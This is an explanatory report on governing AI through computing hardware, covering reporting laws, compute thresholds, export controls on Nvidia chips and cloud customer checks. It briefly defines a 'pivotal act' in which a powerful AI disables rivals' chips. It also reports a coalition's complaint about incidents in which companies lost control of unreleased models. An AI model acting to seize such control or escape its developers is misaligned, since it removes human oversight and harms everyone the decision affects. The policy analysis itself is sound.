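# Measures for controlling AI computing power, from reporting rules to the forcible disabling of data centres

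## Why chips are controlled, and the range of measures

Compute governance is the control of AI through the hardware it runs on. "Compute", short for computing power, means both the processing an AI system needs and the specialised chips that supply it. Governments took up the idea mainly out of rivalry. In October 2022 the United States barred the sale of the most capable AI chips to Chinese organisations, and a year later President Biden ordered AI companies to report their largest training runs to the government. Researchers have since proposed further measures, including chips that an authority could switch off remotely, and a few writers on deterrence have discussed sabotaging or bombing data centres.

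*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the fullest early case for governing AI through controls on chips. Its nineteen authors did not agree on which measures were desirable. Several worked at OpenAI, a leading AI developer. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues conceded in a summary for general readers, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, that this gave people good reason to be suspicious.

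### Training, running and counting

Building an AI model and using it are separate jobs. During training, a developer passes huge quantities of text, images or other data through a neural network, which is a program containing billions of adjustable numbers, and software nudges the numbers until the network's outputs improve. The final set of numbers, the weights, is the model: anyone who copies the file and has enough chips can run it. Running it, to answer a question or write some code, goes by the name of inference. A single answer costs very little next to a training run, but a popular model gives an enormous number of answers. OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between research and training on one side and serving its users on the other, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI hardware.)

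Analysts measure a training run by its total FLOP, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and a chip by how many it can do per second (FLOP/s). The Biden order required notice of training runs at the level of 10²⁶ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, does at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training, and a well-managed run gets perhaps 40% of that. One chip would therefore need 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) seconds, or nearly eight thousand years, to complete a run of that size. Twenty thousand chips working together would need just under five months.

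A cluster is many AI chips connected by a fast network so that they can work on a single task. The network must be fast because the chips keep exchanging results as they work. Sastry and colleagues give the example of an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s, which would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling.

Chips differ, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak speed by that of an H100 and multiply by the number of chips. In an example from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the peak speed of an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion leaves out memory and software, and Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training. On this measure, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind about 1.6 million and Anthropic about 1.2 million, though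 the margins of error are wide enough that DeepMind may have been using the most.

### Why chips and not data or algorithms

One reason to control compute is that it seems to make a great difference to what AI can do. Researchers have found "scaling laws", by which a model's score on its training task improves smoothly and predictably as compute, data and model size grow. The laws predict less reliably when a model will pick up a particular skill. Developers acted on these laws, and Sastry and colleagues report that the compute behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months, a 350-million-fold rise over thirteen years. The amount of computing a dollar buys doubled only every two years or more, so developers made up the difference by spending more and building larger clusters.

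Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to control than data, algorithms or human talent because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and comes from a concentrated supply chain. They rate compute high on all four properties and the other three ingredients of AI high on none.

Large computing clusters are easy to detect because of their size. One fills a building the area of several football fields, needs planning permits and a great deal of electricity, and shows up on satellite images, whereas an algorithm fits on a memory stick. But satellite images do not show what the chips inside are doing, and Sastry and colleagues grant that a determined owner might build underground. The most visible sites also hold only a minority of AI compute. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported that Epoch AI had counted more than sixty very large AI data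 centres, running or under construction, as of July 2026. They had about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of the AI compute deployed worldwide. An inspector who watched only these sites would miss most AI compute, although one would expect the biggest training runs to take place there.

A good is excludable if its holder can keep others from using it. Chips are excludable because whoever has one can unplug it, and a chip that is busy with one customer's work cannot do another's. Published algorithms are not excludable. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption method and failed, since anyone who had read about it could use it. Chips also get past controls, but more slowly. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared customs records for 2024 and 2025 and found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server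 imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. This gap is indirect evidence, but if smuggling explains it, many chips evaded the export ban. Still, a smuggler has to move every box, whereas a thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole model at once.

Quantifiability is the least contested of the properties. An inspector can count chips and read their speed off a specification sheet, but nobody has a comparable measure of a research team's quality. The way chips are used also leaves traces. Heim and colleagues point out that a cluster serving customers needs constant internet traffic, while a training cluster mostly reads data stored on site, so a data-centre operator can often guess which kind a customer is running without opening the customer's files.

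These properties help much more with controlling training than with controlling a model once it is trained. Running one copy of a finished model may take only a few dozen chips, which are easy to overlook, and the weights are as easy to copy as any other file. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on the use of AI cannot be enough for the gravest risks and that someone must also monitor its development.

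The main weakness of controlling compute is that better algorithms and better chips keep lowering the amount needed for any given ability. Control can keep working if the danger comes from the most capable models of the time, because as long as more compute produces better models, the best ones will come from a few very large clusters. But if the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, such as enough knowledge to help design a pathogen, the compute needed to reach it falls every year and eventually drops below any limit, as it already has for some specialised systems. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. A limit low enough to cover a dangerous model of that size would also cover a great many harmless ones.

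### Who makes the chips

A few companies dominate key stages of AI chip production. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the sole maker of the machines that print the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, a technology that took decades and billions of dollars to develop. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses those machines to manufacture the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit next to each processor and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies make this memory. Jie (2026), in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*, gives their shares of revenue for the second quarter of 2026 as 50% for SK hynix and 33% for Samsung, both South Korean, and 18% for the American company Micron.

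Nvidia, also American, designs most AI chips, but a smaller share than it used to. Sastry and colleagues put its share above 90% in 2024, counting only graphics processors for data centres. Google and Amazon design other kinds of AI chips. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of chip sales that includes these, puts Nvidia's share at about 65.5% of the compute shipped in the last quarter of 2025, with Google at a little over a fifth and China's Huawei at about 3%. A government that controlled only Nvidia would now miss a good part of the market. Controls on chip manufacturing would miss much less, since TSMC makes Google's chips as well as Nvidia's.

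Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from companies like these. Compute is even more concentrated by country. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72% of the compute delivered since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China.

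The concentration that makes control practical also determines who can exercise it. The United States can attach conditions to Nvidia's sales, while Brazil has no such leverage. Since 19 November 2026, Brazil has been one of five countries newly subject to an American licence requirement for advanced AI chips, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt.

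### The measures in order of force

| Measure | Who acts, and on whom | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | A government makes AI developers or data-centre owners disclose large training runs or clusters | In law |
| Registration | A government or international body makes chip makers and owners record who holds which chips | Proposals |
| Export controls | A state stops companies from selling chips to certain foreign buyers without a licence | In law |
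| Cloud identity checks | A government makes compute providers establish who their customers are | Partly in law; wider duties in proposals |
| Location verification | A government, usually through the chip maker, checks that a buyer's chips are where the buyer says | Proposals |
| Remote disablement | A government or chip maker stops or limits chips that somebody else owns | Proposals |
| Sabotage | A state damages a rival's AI project, mostly by cyber means and usually in secret | Only in theory, where AI is concerned |
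| Kinetic strikes | A state's armed forces destroy a rival's data centre | Only in theory, as a way to control AI |

The law on the mildest measures is less settled than the table suggests. President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, so the clearest case of a legal duty that depends on compute is now in the EU's AI Act. The Act places extra requirements on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, as *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) notes.

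The "partly" in the row on cloud checks refers to the same American rule that applied to Brazil. The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre in the world that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim is to stop anyone getting round the restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". The rule does not require a general identity check, but a supplier can hardly comply without finding out who rents the machines.

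The rows are only roughly in order. A location check takes nothing away from an honest owner, while an export ban can leave a would-be buyer with no chips, so ranking the measures by the burden they impose would put the location check first. It comes later here because it still applies to the chip after the sale, inside a building in another country. The table omits subsidies because they don't force anyone to do anything, although Sastry and colleagues reasonably count giving universities cheap access to chips as compute governance.

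### Three tests and two terms

Some tests are needed to compare measures as unlike as a reporting form and a missile.

Consent is agreement to a measure by those it binds. A tenant who signs a lease with an inspection clause consents to the landlord's visits, but this does not give the consent of the tenant's lodger, who signed nothing. Discussions of chip controls always need to specify whose consent is meant, because the manufacturer, the buyer, the state where the data centre stands and a rival state may each give a different answer.

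A measure is reciprocal if the party imposing it is also subject to it, or would accept it from others. Two neighbours who both stop playing music at eleven have a reciprocal rule. A neighbour who complains to the police about the other's parties while still holding their own is not acting reciprocally.

A measure is reversible if the target can return to its earlier position once the measure ends, at a stated cost and delay. Clamping a car's wheel is reversible because the driver can pay the fine and drive off an hour later, whereas crushing the car is irreversible even if the driver receives compensation.

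Hardening means making one's own society or systems harder to harm, without disabling anything others have. Stockpiling vaccines and fixing security holes in the software that runs a power grid are both examples.

A pivotal act is a single deliberate action that permanently changes who can build dangerous AI, usually by preventing everyone else from building it. In the standard example, a project builds a very powerful AI first and uses it to disable every rival's chips. People disagree sharply about whether anyone should plan for such an act.

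Most people who debate controls on computing power accept that chips are easier to control than ideas. They disagree mainly about how far the controls should go, and some of them oppose any controls at all.

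## The case for stopping at reporting and registration

The mildest position is that governments should find out who is training large AI models, and on what hardware, and do no more until they know more. Officials learn most of what they know about advanced AI from the companies that build it, and a government that cannot see a problem is likely to ignore it or overreact to it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a study of California's AI law for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma": a legislature that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure eases the dilemma because it produces the evidence that later laws will need. Companies still design their own safeguards, but they have to publish what they are doing, and public bodies check it. The findings in the California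 Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) make the same argument more briefly, stating that reporting lets a government notice a dangerous capability when it emerges, and respond.

Supporters also argue that a company that files a report keeps its chips, its model and its customers. If the danger turns out to be imaginary, a reporting rule has wasted some lawyers' time, whereas a mistaken export ban deprives somebody of hardware for years. Disclosure does carry some risk, though a small one compared with losing the chips, because a list of the world's largest clusters and their addresses would interest thieves and foreign spies, and a leak could not be undone.

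The position is best understood as stopping at reporting until the reports give a reason to go further, since hardly anyone wants to stop there for good. Singer and colleagues write that California's law should not be the last word, and they expect the state to need more, particularly if AI systems take over AI research. One of them has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the state office that receives the companies' incident reports.

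### Estimating the size of a training run

A law that singles out large training runs needs a way to measure them, preferably before they start. The usual estimate is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the total number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text, typically short words or parts of longer ones) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The network first multiplies each parameter by an incoming value and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. The software then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations.

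Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, which is about the size of the largest Llama 3.1 model that Meta released in 2024:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

The result is 3.6 times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and a little over a third of the 10²⁶ that American laws use. To reach 10²⁶ with a network of the same size, the developer would need to train it on about 42 trillion tokens.

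For "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, N is the number of parameters used per token. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 40 billion per token counts as 40 billion, and an inspector who used the full trillion would overestimate the run's compute 25-fold.

Someone who knows nothing about the model can estimate its training compute from the hardware used. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, the run above would take about 190,000 chip-weeks, and more than twice as many at realistic speeds. A cloud company could use this method to check a customer's declared figure against its own billing records, without seeing the customer's code.

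Neither method is exact, and the law does not prescribe a standard one. Heim and Koessler think this matters little because the largest runs have been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the developer in the example would pass 10²⁶ in around nine months, however the estimate is rounded.

### Who reports what

| Rule | Who must report | What, and when | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
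| US executive order (October 2023, revoked January 2025) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; owners of clusters above 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Planned and current training runs, security of the weights, test results; location and capacity of clusters | $10,000 or a year in prison, under the Defense Production Act |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks; serious incidents without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
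| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with the fullest duties for those whose revenue exceeds $500 million | A published safety framework, a report with each new model, incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California, plus a disclosure statement to the state; incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
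| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | As in California | As in New York, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The American order required the most information about work in progress. According to Heim and Koessler, a company had to tell the government about any current or planned work on a model above the threshold, how it protected the weights from theft, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order.

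In the EU, a model that passes the threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The provider may argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model as risky. The EU law already requires more than a notice from the provider of a model with this status. Heim and Koessler note that the provider must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers.

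The three state laws are very similar. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and New York requires the same frameworks and model reports as California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A framework is a document explaining how the developer will handle catastrophic risks. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, a large developer must publish its framework and comply with it, so the state can punish a company for breaking its own promises. The Attorney General enforces this, and, according to another legislative analysis, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports. California does not require notice of a training run, so the public may first hear of a model when the company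 releases it.

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, after the legislature passed an early version in 2025. The act gives a new office in the Department of Financial Services the power to write detailed rules. The Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that before large developers develop or operate a frontier model in the state, they must tell the department who they are and, if privately held, who owns them. They also share the cost of running the scheme. Illinois requires a similar filing. A summary by the technology reseller Carahsoft says that Illinois developers have 24 hours to report an incident if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury, and that private citizens cannot sue under the Illinois act.

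### Models, clusters and chips

Nearly all of these duties concern models. Developers declare what they have trained, and one that says nothing may escape notice. The revoked American order also covered clusters, which are harder to hide. Its threshold of 10²⁰ FLOP/s corresponds to roughly 100,000 H100s in one data centre, which would complete 10²⁶ operations in about a month at the 40% efficiency of a well-managed run. The owner had to report the cluster whether or not anyone was training a large model on it. None of the laws now in the table has an equivalent requirement.

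A register of chip owners would go further. Sastry and colleagues describe an international register in which each AI chip has a unique identifier, and makers, sellers and resellers report every transfer. A single country could keep a similar register for chips on its own soil. The filings in New York and Illinois register only companies, and a company can file without mentioning any chips.

A chip register is attractive because it doesn't depend on anyone's candour about models. It would also help with disputes about where chips went. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China through a customer, Megaspeed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed Huang on an earlier assurance that he had counted every chip shipped to Megaspeed. Huang said he had not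 known of any diversion. With a register, Congress would have had its own records to compare with Nvidia's.

But a register shows only who has the chips, not how they are used. Suppose a company registers 100,000 H100s and reports one training run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. At 40% efficiency, the chips could have performed about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in that time, so the reported run used only 3% of their capacity. The company may have used the rest to serve customers, or for a dozen undeclared training runs of 10²⁶ operations each. To find out which, a government would need the data-centre operator's records or an inspection, both of which go beyond registration.

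### Whether thresholds still measure risk

Heim and Koessler defend the compute threshold as a first filter, a quick way for a regulator to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look. Training compute is easy to calculate, a developer can estimate it before training begins, and cutting it usually makes the model worse. It also tracks the developer's budget, so a threshold keeps small companies out of scope. Tests of what a model can do are a better guide to its dangers, but nobody can run them before the model is trained. In this scheme, the regulator uses the threshold to choose which developers to examine, then decides what safeguards each one needs based on that examination.

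The computer scientist Sara Hooker, who then ran the AI company Cohere's research lab, criticised compute thresholds in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her verdict that hard-coded thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argued that the compute needed for any given ability keeps falling, and that some work improves a model's abilities while adding little to its total training compute. The second argument has grown stronger since 2024.

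One kind of work is inference. A model often does better if it writes out its reasoning before answering, or makes many attempts and keeps the best. The 400-billion-parameter model in the example needs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. Ten million tokens of reasoning would take 8 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a four-millionth of its training compute, yet might solve a hard problem that a quick answer would not. The model's training total, and so its legal status, would not change. Once it has processed 45 trillion tokens across all users, three times the number it was trained on, its owner has used as much compute to run it as to train it.

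Later stages of training are a harder problem for Heim and Koessler. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text (pre-training), and then improve it with smaller sets of examples (fine-tuning) or by having it attempt tasks and rewarding good attempts (reinforcement learning). Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training. They wrote that the later stages usually took about 1% as much compute, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Their recommendation was reasonable in early 2024, but in July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI said it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning on the scale of pre-training. If the developer in the example did the same, its total would double to 7.2 × 10²⁵.

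Later training can greatly improve a model even when it uses little compute. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the low end, the example model would perform like one trained with 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations, well above the American threshold, though its official total might have risen by only 1%.

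Legislators have mostly disagreed with Heim and Koessler about which compute to count. A recital in the EU's AI Act includes compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change by the developer. That deals with the doubling in the Grok case, but not with a 1% increase in compute that has a large effect.

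Distillation is the hardest gap to close. A developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a strong "teacher", and the student gains much of the teacher's ability. Training a student with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ operations, a fiftieth of the example model's total and far below every general threshold in the table. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes an early text of the act that would have covered distilled models costing more than $5 million in compute, but not cheaper ones.

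Thresholds can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed 10²⁶, with the count rising faster each year. The state laws limit the burden by reserving the heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but a start-up with billions in investment and nothing yet to sell would also avoid them.

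Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, accept many of the criticisms but conclude that regulators use training compute because it identifies potentially dangerous systems easily, if imperfectly. This seems right about false alarms, since the developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold only has to fill in some forms. It is a weaker answer to the problem of dangerous models below the threshold, because their developers don't have to report them and the regulator has no reason to look. An initial filter is also useful only if further checks follow. Heim and Koessler expect evaluations to follow notification, so their argument supports reporting as a first step in regulation but gives little support to stopping there.

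### What disclosure cannot do alone

In September 2026 a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Consumer Reports wrote to US Senate leaders that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. The coalition complained that companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models, and that neither lawmakers nor the public could tell whether companies were keeping their own commitments. It wanted the government, rather than companies, to set the standards and require independent audits.

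The coalition's complaint about secrecy is partly an argument for better disclosure. If companies hide incidents, a legal duty to report them, backed by a large fine, may help, and the New York and Illinois duties had not yet begun when the coalition wrote. But a $1 million fine is only 0.2% of a year's sales even for a company at the bottom of the range, with $500 million in revenue.

The complaint about standards is more serious. California can punish a developer for breaking its framework, but the developer writes the framework and can make it easy to follow by promising little. Even an honest report may not prevent harm. Suppose a developer tells California that its new model can help an amateur make a pathogen, and that it plans to release the model on Friday. SB 53 gives the state no power to prevent the release. The state can warn people or pass another law, but a public release of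 the weights would be irreversible within hours. Disclosure works best when there is time between the warning and the harm, and the argument for waiting for more evidence also assumes there will be time.

### From reporting towards permission

The first proposals in Congress resembled the states' early measures. The original FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed in July 2026, would have required risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. It also aimed to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September, Gold's *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (2026) reported on a Senate measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission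 enforce disclosure by certain AI companies.

By early December three bills went well beyond reporting and registration. Hashim and colleagues, who welcome all three, report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act, now led by Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive. It sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator could block a developer's model even though the developer had no fixed list of requirements to meet.

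Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. In an earlier piece, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that only legislation would make every company accept them. Both the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act leave testing to independent organisations.

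The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are deployed, even internally. Models would have to meet federal standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors' announcement, presents these rules as a minimum that states may exceed. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models gain abilities, or limit the inputs to their development, which include compute. The amount of training compute that requires a developer to publish a report in California could become a legal maximum under this bill.

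Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the Act's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, so the government might have to use it before most of the testing meant to inform such a decision was in place.

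## The case for denying rivals chips and rented computing

A reporting law binds only the developers a government can fine. A Chinese laboratory with no customers in California files no incident reports there, and American officials worried about what it is building have little leverage over it except the chips it needs. Supporters of denial want to use that leverage. They expect whoever has the most computing power to have the most capable AI, and they think a country that is ahead should not sell a military rival the means to catch up.

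Concern about military use explains why the American controls cover ordinary companies. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which is meant to make the best commercial AI available to the armed forces. If the policy works, banning sales only to the armed forces achieves little, because they can get what they want from a company that bought its chips legally.

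Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in a 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, that the most powerful AI systems will need millions of chips, so China will fall behind, at least for a time, if it cannot get them. He added that the leader might make a temporary lead permanent, because AI can help to build better AI. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from denying them chips, which is a reason to check the argument but does not refute it.

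The delay that denial might cause depends on how much less compute the rival has than the leader. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, as Heim and Koessler found, a rival with a quarter of the leader's compute is about a year behind, and one with a tenth is about 20 months behind. This assumes that the rival's compute grows as fast as the leader's and that its algorithms are as good.

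Denial also involves no violence. When officials refuse a licence, the chips the buyer already owns keep working, and the officials can approve the next application. The target mainly loses time. Rasser and Wolf (2022), in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, thought the Biden administration had timed the controls well, despite some flaws in the rules. Timing matters because a ban is most effective while the buyer has no good substitute, and in 2022 China made no AI chip as good as Nvidia's.

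### How an export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of goods that exporters may not send to certain places without a licence. Whether an AI chip is on the list depends mainly on its "total processing performance", or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. A chip handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so its TPP is much the same whichever speed the maker advertises. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The main limit is 4,800, just below the 4,992 of the A100, Nvidia's best chip before the H100.

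An exporter can still apply for a licence to ship a chip above the limit, and BIS decides according to a stated policy. Under a "presumption of denial" it refuses unless there is a special reason to agree, while under "case-by-case review" the exporter has a real chance of approval.

Export controls depend on the buyer as well as the destination. BIS's blacklist, the Entity List, covers organisations that need a licence for goods others may buy freely. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains that since November 2023 exporters have also needed a licence to supply controlled chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the company receives them. BIS repeated this in guidance of May 2026, after its decision not to enforce a different rule caused some confusion.

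American law also applies to chips after they have been exported. A Malaysian firm that legally buys a server and resells it to a buyer in Shenzhen is re-exporting it, and needs an American licence. The United States also claims authority over chips made in Taiwan, because TSMC makes them with American technology. This is an unusually broad claim for one country to make, but the controls would not work without it, since hardly any of the chips are made in American factories.

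Enforcement often depends on what the seller knew. In a letter to Nvidia (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren cites BIS guidance on "red flags", such as an order that makes no sense for the buyer's business. A seller that cannot explain a red flag and ships anyway risks being treated as if it had known where the goods were going.

### American policy since 2022

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Memory speed (terabytes a second) | Sales to China |
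|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2.0 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 3.4 | Free until October 2023 |
| H20 | about 2,400 | 4.0 | Free until April 2025, then under licence |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 4.8 | Presumption of denial until January 2026, then case-by-case review |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 8.0 | Too fast for the January 2026 policy |

The rules of October 2022 covered chips, chip-making machines and supercomputers, but they left an obvious loophole. A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded the processing limit and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia cut the connection speed to 400 gigabytes a second and kept selling. The H800 was an H100 altered in this way. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* finds that BIS relied too much on connection speed and underestimated how far a buyer could get with large numbers of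 weaker chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed the loophole a year later. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection test and limited processing alone. Nvidia then designed the H20, with less than a sixth of the H100's processing speed. To match 20,000 H100s, a Chinese developer would need about 134,000 H20s, and the chips alone would draw nearly four times as much power. But the H20 reads its memory faster than the H100 does, and generating an answer often involves more time waiting for memory than calculating. The H20 was therefore poor for training but still good for running models. The limit was reasonable when training mattered most, but it became less effective once developers began to spend heavily on long reasoning.

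According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, a later update to the controls added 140 organisations to the Entity List, including some in Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and rewarded allies that adopted similar controls. In its last week, the Biden administration issued a worldwide rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the Diffusion Rule. It let eighteen close allies buy chips almost freely and capped sales to most other countries at around 50,000 H100s each over three years. It also controlled the weights of the most advanced unpublished models for the first time.

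The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. It had tightened policy on China in April, telling Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 there. In July it changed course and promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales.

A larger reversal came in December 2025, when Trump said that the United States would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip with more than six times the processing speed of the H20, according to Reuters' *Timeline* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Its conditions are strict on paper. Shipments of a chip to China may not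 exceed half of what American customers receive, the exporter must show that Chinese orders will not delay American ones, the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and every shipment must undergo testing before it leaves the United States.

A cap of half the American volume restricts sales to China only loosely. If Nvidia sold a million H200s in the United States, it could sell 500,000 to China, several times the number of chips that most estimates say smugglers moved in a year. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that such sales would help Chinese developers build better frontier models and make enforcement harder. Few legal sales seem to have followed at first, since Jensen Huang said in April 2026 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had dropped to zero.

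These decisions are hard to explain with a single theory. The government had little reason to ban the H20 unless it believed a compute lead was vital to its security, and if it believed that, it would not have offered to sell the lead for a share of the revenue. The reversals make denial harder to judge, because no version of the policy stayed in place for long, but they do not show that it is a mistake.

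### What a cloud company can see

For years, Chinese companies could rent chips they were not allowed to buy. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. The speech-recognition company iFlyTek rented A100s through third parties while on the Entity List, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. The Institute for Security and Technology now considers renting the easiest way around the controls.

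The proposed remedy is to check the identity of cloud customers. The idea comes from banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to establish who is opening an account and to report suspicious behaviour. Cloud providers already have each customer's name, means of payment and the internet addresses they log in from. Because providers charge by the hour, they also know how many chips of each type a customer used and for how long.

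A cloud provider can calculate from a customer's bill the largest training run the customer could have done. A customer who rents 5,000 H100s for 60 days, for example, can do about 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold. But the provider does not know whether the customer trained a model, ran a chatbot or simulated the weather. Network traffic offers hints, but the provider would have to look inside the customer's files to be sure, which contracts generally forbid and encryption can prevent. The provider also cannot tell from a customer's name who is behind a shell company. A customer can also divide its work among five providers so that each sees only a fifth of it, although this is difficult for a single training run because the chips need to be close together.

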